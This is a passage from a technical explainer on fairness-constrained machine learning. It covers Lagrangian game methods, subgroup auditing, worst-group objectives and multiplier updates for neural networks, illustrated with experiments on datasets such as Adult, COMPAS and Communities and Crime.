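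| | Adult: error | Adult: worst violation | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 35.3% | 4.6 points |
| Shared data | 15.6% | 1.1 points | 35.3% | 3.8 points |
| Separate data | 16.9% | 0.5 points | 37.8% | 0.4 points |

On COMPAS, the network behaved much like the memorising classifier. Even when trained without constraints, it exceeded the limits by only 0.4 points on the training data, so a multiplier player that used the same data had little to correct. Giving the multiplier player separate data nearly eliminated the violation on test data but raised the error by 2.5 points.

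Splitting the data also improved how well the constraints carried over to new data on a US crime dataset. It made little difference on a Google task of matching business listings, where the test violation was 7.2 points with separate data and 7.3 without. In simulations, larger networks benefited more. Splitting is therefore most useful when a model fits its training data far better than new data. For a linear model with plenty of records, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the benefit.

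Under demographic parity, the split can leave all the labelled records to the learner, because an approval rate does not depend on who repaid. The multiplier player can use applicants whose outcomes are unknown, including people the bank refused. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) also uses unlabelled data, correcting a trained regression model on a separate unlabelled sample. Its bound on the constraint violation does not depend on the quality of the original model.

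### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, training on a random 75% of each and testing on the rest.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender; also gender and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
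| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

They tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison included an unconstrained classifier and three other methods:

- reweighting, which changes the weights of training records once to remove the link between group and label;
- relabelling, which changes the labels of training records near the decision boundary;
- post-processing, which adjusts a trained classifier's output separately for each group.

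The game-based method matched or beat the others on curves of test error against constraint violation, within statistical uncertainty. Violations varied far more than errors did, so almost every method could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census, which had the largest relative rise in error. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both measures. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing brought disparities close to zero, but sometimes with a higher error than the game-based method had at a similar disparity.

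Post-processing requires each person's group at decision time, so Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as an input to keep the comparison even. The curves therefore don't show how the game performs for a lender that isn't allowed to use that attribute when scoring applicants.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent results are less favourable. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the exponentiated gradient method with XGBoost on 12 tasks from six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and law school. They compared it with their own model, FairTFM, a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table without further training. A setting called λ, unrelated to the multipliers here, controls how strongly FairTFM favours fairness. The averages on test data were:

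| | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost with exponentiated gradient, smallest gap | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.062 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.803 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.011 |

Exponentiated gradient removed 38% of the gap and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, far less than FairTFM did. Its large loss was in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A mixture of a few yes-or-no classifiers produces only a few distinct scores. The invented bank's mixture of two models, for example, can give an applicant an approval probability of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This matters to a lender that ranks applicants or sets interest rates from the scores, though not to one that needs only decisions.

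The test gap barely changed with the tolerance. It was 0.068 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.062 at 0.50, even though a limit of 0.50 should hardly ever bind. This may be because the experiment varied Fairlearn's `eps`, which in current versions sets the cap and not the limit. If so, we can learn little from the results about the effect of different limits. They still show that a small tolerance in the code is no evidence of a small gap on new data.

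Boubekraoui tested the original method on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, using logistic regression and ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times over. Three datasets and three fairness measures gave nine comparisons of fairness against F1 score. The method was undominated in eight of them with an equalized odds constraint and in six with a parity constraint. A new version with both constraints was undominated in seven. The unconstrained model was undominated in all nine, because no other option had a higher F1 score. On Adult, the parity constraint left wider gaps in error rates than no constraint did, so an audit should also check the requirements that the bank did not train the model to meet.

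### An audit before and after deployment

The audit needs records that were not used in any part of training, including the choice of multipliers, tolerances or snapshots. If the bank holds out 25% of its records, the group of 400 contributes only 100 people. With about 70% of applicants approved, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between this group and everyone else is plus or minus 9.2 points, too wide to confirm a 5-point limit. Even auditing all 400 would only narrow it to plus or minus 4.6 points. To show that the true gap is below 5 points when the measured gap is 3, the bank needs about 2,000 members of the group. It can hold out a larger share of small groups than of large ones, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates overall rates.

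The bank should audit the exact system it will deploy, whether that is a mixture, a single model or a hashed rule. For a random mixture, averaging the applicants' approval probabilities gives a more precise estimate than drawing one decision per applicant.

Each limit then gets its own confidence interval, with three possible results:

- the whole interval is within the limit, so the system passes;
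- the whole interval is beyond the limit, so it fails;
- the interval includes the limit, so the data cannot settle the question.

If 20 constraints are each checked with a 95% confidence interval, on average one interval will miss the true value. Using 99.75% intervals keeps the chance of at least one miss below 5%, but makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide.

Reports often omit confidence intervals. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports a gap of 0.06 on a student performance dataset, just over its limit of 0.05. The dataset has only 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese, so a difference of 0.01 is well within sampling noise. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) instead uses a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. The test can show that a gap exists, but failing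 to detect one in a small sample is no evidence that the system meets its limit.

Small groups and reused data can reverse a conclusion. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's post-processing tool, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. In 5 of 14 cases with a large initial gap, the tool appeared not to help, but each of these results reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data.

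If the system fails the check, the bank can retrain with tighter limits. Suppose the training limit is 5 points and the gap on a validation set is 6.5. Training with a limit of 3.5 allows for the same 1.5-point overshoot, and lowering the limit further leaves room for the confidence interval. The bank can use the multipliers to predict how much accuracy it will lose, and it should recompute B for the smaller slack.

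The bank should choose the new limit on the validation set and save the audit set for the final check. If it keeps retraining until a model passes the audit, it is in effect training on the audit set. A bank that expects up to five attempts can either collect new audit data each time or use 99% intervals instead of 95%, which keeps the overall chance of an error at 5%.

After deployment, the gap in approval rates between groups can change even if the model does not. Suppose the model approves 90% of high-income applicants and 50% of the rest. If 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 have high incomes, the approval rates are 74% and 70%. If a new branch then attracts poorer applicants from group 2, and the group's high-income share drops to 35%, the group's approval rate falls to 64% and the gap grows from 4 points to 10.

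Narla proposes a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small excesses over time instead of judging each period separately. Each period, it adds the amount by which the parity gap exceeds 0.11, and it sends an alert once the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 per period and triggers an alert in the third. Narla tested the monitor only on a simulated shift. If a period includes few members of a group, random variation could also trigger an alert, so periods should be long enough to give reasonably precise rates.

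A bank can monitor demographic parity as soon as it makes decisions. Equalized odds takes longer to check, because repayment can take years and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the meantime, it can track approval rates and changes in the mix of applicants. To estimate the missing outcomes, it must make further assumptions or approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

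## Handling very many constraints and worst-case groups

An audit covers only the groups that the bank lists, and a model can treat every listed group equally while treating their intersections very differently. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu give an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Suppose race and gender each split the population in half, independently, and a classifier approves exactly the black men and the white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every black woman and every white man. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 found the same problem with common methods such as reweighting and post-processing, which often met limits on single attributes but left substantial violations in intersections.

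Adding a constraint for every combination of attributes is one remedy, but it becomes impractical when there are many attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, a group can require, exclude or ignore each one, which makes 3³⁰ groups, or about 200 trillion. Exponentiated gradient's bound on rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so it is 31 times larger than for two constraints. But two multipliers per group would fill 3.3 petabytes, and the program would have to update all of them every round.

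### Finding the worst-treated subgroup

No method can protect every conceivable subgroup, because the people whom a model misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a class of groups that simple rules on the protected attributes can define. One such class is the linear threshold functions, which put a person in the group if a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cutoff. For demographic parity, every group S in the class must satisfy

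(share of people in S) × |approval rate in S − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

The first factor keeps the constraint measurable, since a tiny group has too little data to estimate its approval rate reliably. But it also gives small minorities little protection. With γ = 0.005, the approval rate of a group with 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points, and that of a group with 1% can differ by 50.

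Estimating all these violations at once takes surprisingly little data. The number of records needed for accuracy ε grows like (d₁ + d₂)/ε², ignoring logarithms, where d₁ and d₂ are the VC dimensions of the model class and the group class. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of records that its rules can split in every possible way, which is 19 for linear thresholds on 18 attributes.

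The hard part is finding the worst group, and an ordinary training routine can attempt it. Let pᵢ be the mixture's approval probability for record i, and p̄ the average over all n records. Then

(share in S) × (rate in S − overall rate) = (1/n) Σ over i in S of (pᵢ − p̄).

To find the most favoured group, the auditor trains a classifier to select records, with a loss of p̄ − pᵢ for including record i and zero for leaving it out. To find the least favoured group, it reverses the sign of the loss. In effect, the auditor tries to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

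In the race and gender example, black men and white women have pᵢ − p̄ = 0.5, and everyone else has −0.5. The group of all men scores zero because the values for black men and white men cancel. The group of black men scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which reveals the violation.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of predicting slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the class can do so. This task is computationally hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions and linear thresholds, so practical auditors use heuristics. When a heuristic finds a violation, anyone can check it by recomputing that group's approval rate. Finding no violation is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better search might still find one.

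### The game with the roles changed

An auditor that best responds doesn't need to store a multiplier for every group, because it puts the whole cap B on the worst group. But two players who both best respond can cycle forever, so the learner now has to use the no-regret algorithm.

The learner can't keep a weight for every possible model either, so Kearns and colleagues have it use follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm from Kalai and Vempala. Like follow-the-leader, this algorithm trains on the total of all past costs, but it adds random noise. When two models are nearly tied, the learner picks each with some probability, and these probabilities change gradually from round to round, whereas follow-the-leader can switch abruptly between models.

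Each round has four steps.

1. Add up the costs of approving each record over all the groups that the auditor has penalised so far.
2. Add a random number to each record's total and train a model on the result.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with new random numbers. The trained models together approximate the learner's mixture for this round.
4. Let the auditor search for the worst group under this mixture, and record its choice for the next round.

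The final classifier is a sample from the average of all the rounds' mixtures. The noise takes only n random numbers, however many models are available, because a model's cost is a sum over n records. The learner's average regret is at most

2n^(1/4)(1 + B)/√T.

With B = 1/ν and a number of rounds proportional to √n/ν⁴, the mixture's error is within order ν of the best possible, and its violations exceed γ by at most order ν. This guarantee assumes that both players' training routines find true best responses. It requires only polynomially many rounds but is far from practical. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 105 million rounds. With groups defined by 18 attributes, each round would require training almost two billion models, if the paper's unspecified constant is 1.

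### Fictitious play in practice

For their experiments, Kearns and colleagues switched to fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the average of the other's past choices. Each round needs only a few training calls and no random noise, but convergence can be very slow.

The test used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The constraint covered the false-positive rate (the share of lower-crime communities that the model labels high-crime) in every group that can be defined by a linear threshold on 18 race-related attributes. Both players used linear regression as their training routine, and the cap was 10.

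Errors and violations swung widely at first. Most runs had settled by 6,000 rounds, though a few had not by 8,000. Varying γ produced a range of trade-offs, from an error of 12% with a worst violation of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no violation that the auditor could find. Even the strictest model did better than always predicting low crime, which gives an error of 30%. A violation of 0.025 is not negligible, because it means a gap of 25 percentage points in false-positive rates if a group's lower-crime communities make up 10% of the data.

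All these figures come from the training data, and the auditing used linear regression. The experiment therefore shows that the game can converge to useful models, but not that the strictest model treats all subgroups equally.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Some applications have a modest number of groups but no natural limit on the gaps between them. Minimax group fairness asks instead for the mixture whose worst group does as well as possible:

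minimise over Q the largest of L₁(Q), …, L_k(Q),

where Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. The opponent picks weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to 1, and the payment is Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(h). The learner's best response is to train on the groups in those proportions. The opponent can use exponentiated gradient, which raises the weight of any group with a high loss. Because the weights always sum to 1, the user does not have to choose a cap.

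The minimax objective can give better results than requiring equal errors. Suppose defaults in group 2 are so hard to predict that no model has an error below 19% there, and that the best model achieving 19% has an error of 12% in group 1. Equalizing the errors would mean raising group 1's error to 19% without lowering group 2's. Under the minimax objective, the model is already optimal because its larger error cannot be reduced.

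A worst-group objective would accept a model with errors of 18% on group 1 and 19% on group 2, because only the worst group counts. The opponent puts nearly all its weight on group 2, so reducing the error on group 1 barely changes the learner's objective. A second run can fix this by minimising the overall error with a limit of 19% on each group, which is a standard constrained problem.

### Why groups add to the data needed

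Multi-distribution learning studies how much data a worst-group objective requires. Each of k groups has its own distribution, and the program can request new records from any group. The goal is a worst-group loss within ε of the best that a single model can achieve. Learning one distribution takes about d/ε² records, where d is the VC dimension of the models, so collecting that many from every group takes about dk/ε² in total.

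*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) showed that a finite family of models needs far fewer records, because the two players use data for different purposes.

- The learner has to fit a model to a weighted mixture of the groups. The mixture is itself a single distribution, so this takes about d/ε² records in total.
- The opponent has to measure the loss of a model that already exists. That is one average per group, which takes about 1/ε² records however complex the model is.

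Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of records needed is (d + k)/ε². With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 440,000 records, compared with 40 million for dk/ε².

Infinite families are difficult because the mixture changes every round. Drawing fresh records for each of about 1/ε² rounds raises the learner's share to d/ε⁴. Another method avoids this increase but adds a dk/ε term. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed the remaining gap as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*.

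Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, gave an algorithm that needs (d + k)/ε² records up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The learner reuses its records, keeping a number from each group in proportion to the highest weight that group has ever had. It draws more only when some group's weight has doubled since the last draw. The total is therefore (d + k)/ε² times the sum of the groups' peak weights. That sum could be close to k if each group in turn received nearly all the weight.

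The proof limits how many groups can ever have a large weight. When the learner best responds, a group's weight needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the whole run lasts only about (log k)/ε² rounds. So at most a constant multiple of log k groups ever reach 1/4. A finer version of the argument handles smaller weights.

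Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached almost the same bound. But according to Zhang and colleagues, Peng's algorithm can take exponential time even with a perfect training routine, whereas theirs needs only ordinary training calls.

The result depends on using a random mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single model from the family can require on the order of dk/ε² records, so a lender that insists on a single model can lose the entire saving in data.

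The saving also requires being able to collect more data from whichever group turns out to be hardest. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that, for k groups, about √k rounds of collection are enough to achieve a near-optimal total sample size. With 100 groups, a bank might commission data about ten times, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bank with a fixed archive can't choose which groups to sample, so its smallest group will limit the accuracy.

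### The √N barrier

Some large games remain hard to solve even when a training routine can find best responses quickly. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study games in which both players have N options and can compute a best response to any mixture of the opponent's options in constant time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, approximating the game's value to within 1/4 takes time of order √N in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time √N/ε².

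Best-response calls reduce the running time from order N to order √N, where N is the number of options. This can still be too slow. With 30 attributes and three choices for each, N is 3³⁰ and √N is about 14 million. Doubling the number of attributes squares √N.

The lower bound applies to games with no structure to exploit. The subgroup fairness game has structure because every payoff is linear in a model's predictions on the n records. Follow-the-perturbed-leader uses this linearity, so its running time depends on the number of records, not the number of models.

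A short list of choices on one side also avoids the barrier. With m listed constraints, the work of updating the multipliers depends on m, not on the number of models the learner can choose from. A class of groups with small VC dimension d can supply such a list, because it can split n records in only about nᵈ ways. Cutoffs on a single attribute define at most 1,995 different groups of the 1,994 communities, and the program can check them all. For linear thresholds on 18 attributes, the same bound is around 10⁶³, so listing the groups is infeasible.

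### Multipliers given by a function

Sometimes the program can't search for the worst constraint. For example, a search engine may need to treat two kinds of document fairly for every query, and new queries arrive all the time. If each query had its own multiplier, the program would update that multiplier once, when the query appeared, and might never use it again.

In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) compute the multipliers with a model that maps features zₖ of constraint k to λₖ = λ(zₖ; φ). The multiplier player updates the parameters φ by gradient ascent, so an update based on one constraint also changes the multipliers of similar constraints.

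If this function is too simple, the game enforces weaker constraints than the user wrote. The linear case shows why. Let λₖ = Σⱼ Mₖⱼφⱼ, where the features Mₖⱼ and the parameters φⱼ are non-negative. The penalty in the Lagrangian is then

Σₖ λₖgₖ = Σⱼ φⱼ (Σₖ Mₖⱼgₖ).

Each φⱼ is an ordinary multiplier for the combined constraint Σₖ Mₖⱼgₖ ≤ 0, and nothing enforces the original constraints separately. If all constraints share one multiplier, they only have to hold on average, so one group can exceed its limit by 10 points if another has 10 points to spare. For more complex multiplier functions, the theorem of Narasimhan and colleagues bounds only the patterns of violation that some setting of φ can penalise.

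They tested the effect on Communities and Crime with 535 overlapping groups, defined by minimum shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. The constraints allowed each group's error to exceed the overall error by at most one percentage point. The table compares five multiplier functions with fictitious play, whose auditor checked every group by brute force. It gives the 95th percentile of the constraint violations, in percentage points.

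| Multipliers | Training error | Training violation | Test error | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 5 | 15% | 9 |
| One shared by all groups | 14% | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Linear function | 14% | 3 | 15% | 14 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 14% | 2 | 16% | 10 |
| Network, 2 hidden layers | 21% | −2 | 23% | 7 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 20% | −2 | 21% | 5 |
| Fictitious play | 20% | −2 | 22% | 4 |

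The largest network did about as well as fictitious play, and it did not need to search for the worst group. The simpler functions reduced violations on the training data but not on the test data, where the linear function did worse than training without constraints. Every method still violated the limit for some groups in the test data.

One ranking experiment limited the difference between two error rates for each query. On test queries, the 90th percentile of the violation was 0.28 without constraints, 0.25 with a constraint on the average over queries, and 0.20 with a network that set a multiplier for each query. The ranking error rose from 39.4% to 41.2%.

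Narasimhan and colleagues say the method fails gracefully when it falls back on averages. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) objected that it then solves a different problem from the one posed, and that safety applications can have tens of thousands of constraints that must each hold. Another reviewer pointed out that subgroup auditing needs a way to find violated constraints, while this method relies on the multipliers having a simple pattern. A bank can usually train an auditor for groups defined by a few attributes, and it should run one afterwards even if it trains with a multiplier network. The network is more useful for streams of constraints that no auditor can search.

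### A constraint at every data point

The extreme case is a limit on the loss for every individual. In *Everywhere Learning*, from June 2026, Boero and colleagues ask when a finite sample is enough to learn such a model. The multiplier is now a function λ(z) over all possible data points, though during training it is just one number per record. At the optimum,

λ(z) = (sensitivity of the best loss to the limit at z) / (probability of drawing z).

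A large multiplier marks a point that matters a lot but rarely appears in the data. If the optimal multipliers are bounded, the dual problem's optimal value on the sample approaches its true value at the usual statistical rate, with the constraint error multiplied by the bound.

Without a bound, learning can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose we want the largest θ that does not exceed any possible x, and x can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, but solving the problem on a sample of N records gives the smallest x in the sample. If x is uniform, this error shrinks like 1/N. If values near 0 are so rare that the chance of drawing one below x is about e^(−1/x), the error shrinks like 1/log N. Going from 1,000 records to a million then only halves the error, from about 0.14 to 0.07.

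Capping each multiplier restores the guarantee by letting a few records exceed their limits. Boero and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. HumanEval had far fewer training records than the other, and its records received larger multipliers. Compared with training on the average loss, the capped version raised accuracy by 10.0% on HumanEval and lowered it by 0.7% on the larger benchmark.

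Even with a separate multiplier at every training point, a neural network may still violate its constraints. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained a small network whose output must never fall as its input rises. They enforced the constraint at 200 points, checked it at 10,000, and repeated the training with 100 random seeds. With ordinary multipliers, only 2 of the 100 networks had no violations. Where the constraint holds with a margin, the multiplier drops to zero, so nothing prevents later training steps from violating it again.

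Wiedemann and colleagues add a second network whose output is always positive, and penalise the difference between that output and the first network's slope. The two never match exactly, so the penalty keeps acting on the first network even when it meets the constraint. With this penalty, none of the 100 runs had violations, and the average error rose from 0.091 to 0.096. A network designed so that its output can't fall also had no violations and a lower error of 0.085, but such designs exist for only a few simple constraints.

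## Training neural networks under constraints

Neural networks violate two assumptions behind the earlier guarantees. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, so gradient training may stop far from the best response. Also, the gradient of a rate, such as the share of applicants approved, is zero almost everywhere, so gradient training can't adjust the network to meet a limit on that rate.

The mixture argument can still hold when the problem is non-convex, because it requires only an oracle that returns a model whose Lagrangian is within some α of the minimum. But nobody can certify α for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Cotter and colleagues still replace the oracle with gradient descent, save snapshots of the network during training, and use a linear program to mix them. A bisection search finds the smallest constraint violation that any mixture of the snapshots can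 reach.

### A smooth substitute for the learner alone

Researchers usually get around the missing gradient by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the network's score s. If the network approves an applicant when s is above zero, one choice is the hinge, max(0, 1 + s). The hinge is never below the true value of 0 or 1, but it can be far above it. For example, an applicant with a score of 3 counts as 4 approvals. If both players use the hinge, the game limits hinge values instead of actual approvals.

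Only the learner needs a gradient with respect to the model. To update a multiplier, the program just has to measure the violation, and it can count real decisions for that. Cotter and colleagues build the proxy-Lagrangian on this difference. Let g̃ₖ be a smooth function that is never below the true violation gₖ. The players now have separate goals:

- the learner minimises λ₀f(h) + λ₁g̃₁(h) + … + λₘg̃ₘ(h);
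- the multiplier player maximises λ₁g₁(h) + … + λₘgₘ(h).

The weights λ₀, …, λₘ are non-negative and sum to 1. The ratio λₖ/λ₀ acts as an ordinary multiplier, and no cap B is needed. The multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to any constraint the model violates, and by moving it back to the loss when the model satisfies every constraint with slack.

One player's gain is no longer the other's loss, so the minimax theorem does not apply. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is computationally hard in general, but a weaker condition is enough here.

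### Why the multiplier player needs swap regret

Ordinary regret compares the multiplier player with its best fixed choice. Swap regret compares it with every rule of the form "whenever I put weight on option i, put it on option j instead", with a separate j for each i. Write p₀ = 0 for the payoff of putting weight on the loss and pₖ = gₖ for the payoff of limit k. Over T rounds the swap regret is

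Σᵢ maxⱼ Σₜ λᵢₜ(pⱼ(hₜ) − pᵢ(hₜ)),

where λᵢₜ is the weight on option i in round t.

The final mixture gives each model hₜ a probability proportional to λ₀ₜ, its round's weight on the loss. The learner minimises λ₀f, so its regret bound controls the loss only under this weighting. To bound the violation, consider the rule that moves all the weight on the loss to limit j. It would have gained Σₜ λ₀ₜgⱼ(hₜ), which cannot exceed the swap regret. Dividing by the total weight on the loss gives

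violation of limit j ≤ (swap regret per round)/(average λ₀).

A small example shows why ordinary regret is not enough. In half of the rounds, the multiplier player puts all the weight on the loss, and the learner picks a model that exceeds the first limit by 10 points. In the other half, the multiplier player puts all the weight on the second limit, and the learner picks a model that stays 10 points inside the first. Both models meet the second limit exactly. The multiplier player's total payoff is zero, and no fixed choice would have earned more, so its ordinary regret is zero. But the final mixture contains only the first model. Moving the weight from the loss to the first limit would have gained the multiplier player 0.10 in half of the rounds, or an average of 0.05 per round. Dividing by the average λ₀ of 0.5 gives 0.10, which is exactly the mixture's violation.

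With an ordinary Lagrangian and a cap, low ordinary regret would still bound the violation by roughly 1/B, because the substitutes are never below the true violations, but more rounds would not tighten this bound. With low swap regret, the bound shrinks to zero as long as the average λ₀ stays away from zero. If some model meets every substitute limit with slack γ and losses lie between 0 and 1, the average λ₀ is at least about γ/(1 + γ) once both regrets are small. For γ = 0.05, the violation is then at most 21 times the swap regret per round.

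The algorithm keeps a table with one column per option, which specifies how to redistribute that option's weight. In every round, it sets λ to the weights that the table leaves unchanged, then updates each column by exponentiated gradient, in proportion to the weight on its option. The regret bound grows like √((m + 1) log(m + 1)), compared with √log(m + 1) for ordinary exponentiated gradient. With 100 constraints, the same accuracy takes about 100 times as many rounds.

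The accuracy guarantee compares the mixture only with models that meet the substitute limits, and sometimes no model meets them. The hypothetical bank limits the gap between approval rates to 5 points in either direction. To ensure the substitute is never too low, each refusal must also be replaced with the hinge max(0, 1 − s). For every applicant, the two hinges add up to at least 2, so the bank's two substitute violations add up to at least 1.9, and no model can meet both limits. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a short range of scores stays close to the true rate and avoids this problem, but it is not convex, so the theorem again requires an oracle.

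### The experiments

Cotter and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult income data with a linear model. Among people with high incomes, each of four groups had to receive positive predictions at a rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives each group's rate on test data as a percentage of the overall rate. Both constrained models are mixtures of three snapshots.

| | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
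|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5 | 102 | 81.6 | 101 |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106 | 99.0 | 111 | 101 |
| Hinge for the learner only | 14.2% | 94.4 | 101 | 94.9 | 100 |

When both players used the hinge, two groups ended up well past the requirement and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy did not fall when only the learner used it. That model met the limits exactly on the training data but slightly violated them on the test data, because it had no margin for differences between the two datasets.

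The second experiment used a neural network, but with the ordinary Lagrangian, because its constraints were smooth losses. The network had to recognise handwritten digits in four differently corrupted datasets while keeping the worst of the four errors low. A network trained on all the data together had test errors between 1.75% and 1.92%, compared with 1.62% to 1.67% for the constrained run. The linear program put all its weight on one snapshot, so the result was a single network, although the theory allows for a mixture.

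### One gradient step each per batch

Few users can afford to train a network to completion in every round. The common method gives each player one step per batch of data:

1. Compute the loss and the violations on the batch.
2. Add the multiplier step size times each violation to its multiplier, and replace negative values with zero.
3. Update the network along the gradient of the Lagrangian at the new multipliers, with any standard optimiser.

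For a rate constraint, the program counts real decisions in step 2 and uses the smooth substitute in step 3. This keeps the main idea of the proxy-Lagrangian but drops swap regret, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Updating the multipliers before the model's parameters is better than updating both at once. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) reports that alternating steps stay bounded in the simple bilinear games where simultaneous steps spiral outwards. Alternating adds almost no computation here. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so the program can reuse the loss and violations from step 1.

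*Cooper* (2025) describes a PyTorch library of the same name that implements this loop. The user writes one function that returns the loss and the constraint violations, and attaches a multiplier to each constraint. The library wraps one optimiser for the network and another for the multipliers, and a single call computes the Lagrangian, its gradients and both updates. The rest of the training code, including data loading and the Adam optimiser, can stay the same.

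The added computing time is small. Ramirez and colleagues measured an increase of 5.2% on a small classification task and 1.6% on a task that limited a network's number of non-zero parameters.

The multiplier needs its own step size, which is usually easier to choose than a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as multiplier step sizes and as penalty coefficients. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within one percentage point of 70%, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier did not grow fast enough before training ended. The 14 smallest penalty coefficients left the average at 54% or below, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. The coefficient that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, against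 84% for the constrained method. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a coefficient that worked.

Small batches make the measured constraint violations noisy. In an experiment with ten race and gender groups, Sohrabi and colleagues therefore updated the network after every batch but updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using violations measured on the whole training set.

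### Overshoot and oscillation

A multiplier updated by gradient ascent is a running total of past violations. If the model violates a constraint for a long time, the total grows large and takes a while to shrink after the model satisfies the constraint. Until then, the penalty pushes the model further inside the limit than necessary, which reduces accuracy. Once the multiplier has fallen too far, the model violates the constraint again. On a plot, the violation drops well below zero after first crossing it, or the multiplier and the violation keep rising and falling in turn.

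Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying part of each step into the next, tends to make this worse for multipliers. Sohrabi and colleagues show that momentum raises the multiplier more when the violation is already shrinking and less when it is growing.

Another simple remedy is to reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies the corresponding constraint with room to spare. This prevents overshoot, but one lucky batch can trigger a reset. It also works poorly for constraints that hold with equality at the solution, since their multipliers should stay positive.

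### Augmented Lagrangian and controller updates

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term for the violation. While a constraint is active, the learner minimises

f(h) + λg(h) + (c/2)g(h)²,

where c sets the strength of the damping. The gradient of this expression is the gradient of f plus (λ + cg) times the gradient of g. In effect, the learner faces a multiplier of λ + cg, which rises as soon as a violation appears and falls as soon as it shrinks.

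One example is minimising cos x with sin x at most 0.5, which no fixed penalty can solve. The best allowed point is x = 0.524, where the correct multiplier is 0.577. The ordinary Lagrangian curves downwards there, with a second derivative of −1.15, so gradient steps move away from the solution even when the multiplier is correct. The quadratic term adds 0.75c to the second derivative, making it positive and the solution stable when c is above 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues ran a damped method on this problem with limits on sin x from 0.1 to 0.8 and recovered the best allowed point every time.

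Their method was a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard tool for holding a machine at a set speed or temperature. It sets the multiplier to a running total of violations plus a multiple of the current violation. That sum is the λ + cg of the augmented Lagrangian, which is why Ramirez and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. As a change per round, the rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + κᵢgₜ + κₚ(ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁).

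Here gₜ is the latest violation, ξₜ is a smoothed average of recent violations, κᵢ is the ordinary step size and κₚ controls the damping. Without smoothing, setting κₚ equal to κᵢ gives the optimistic gradient update.

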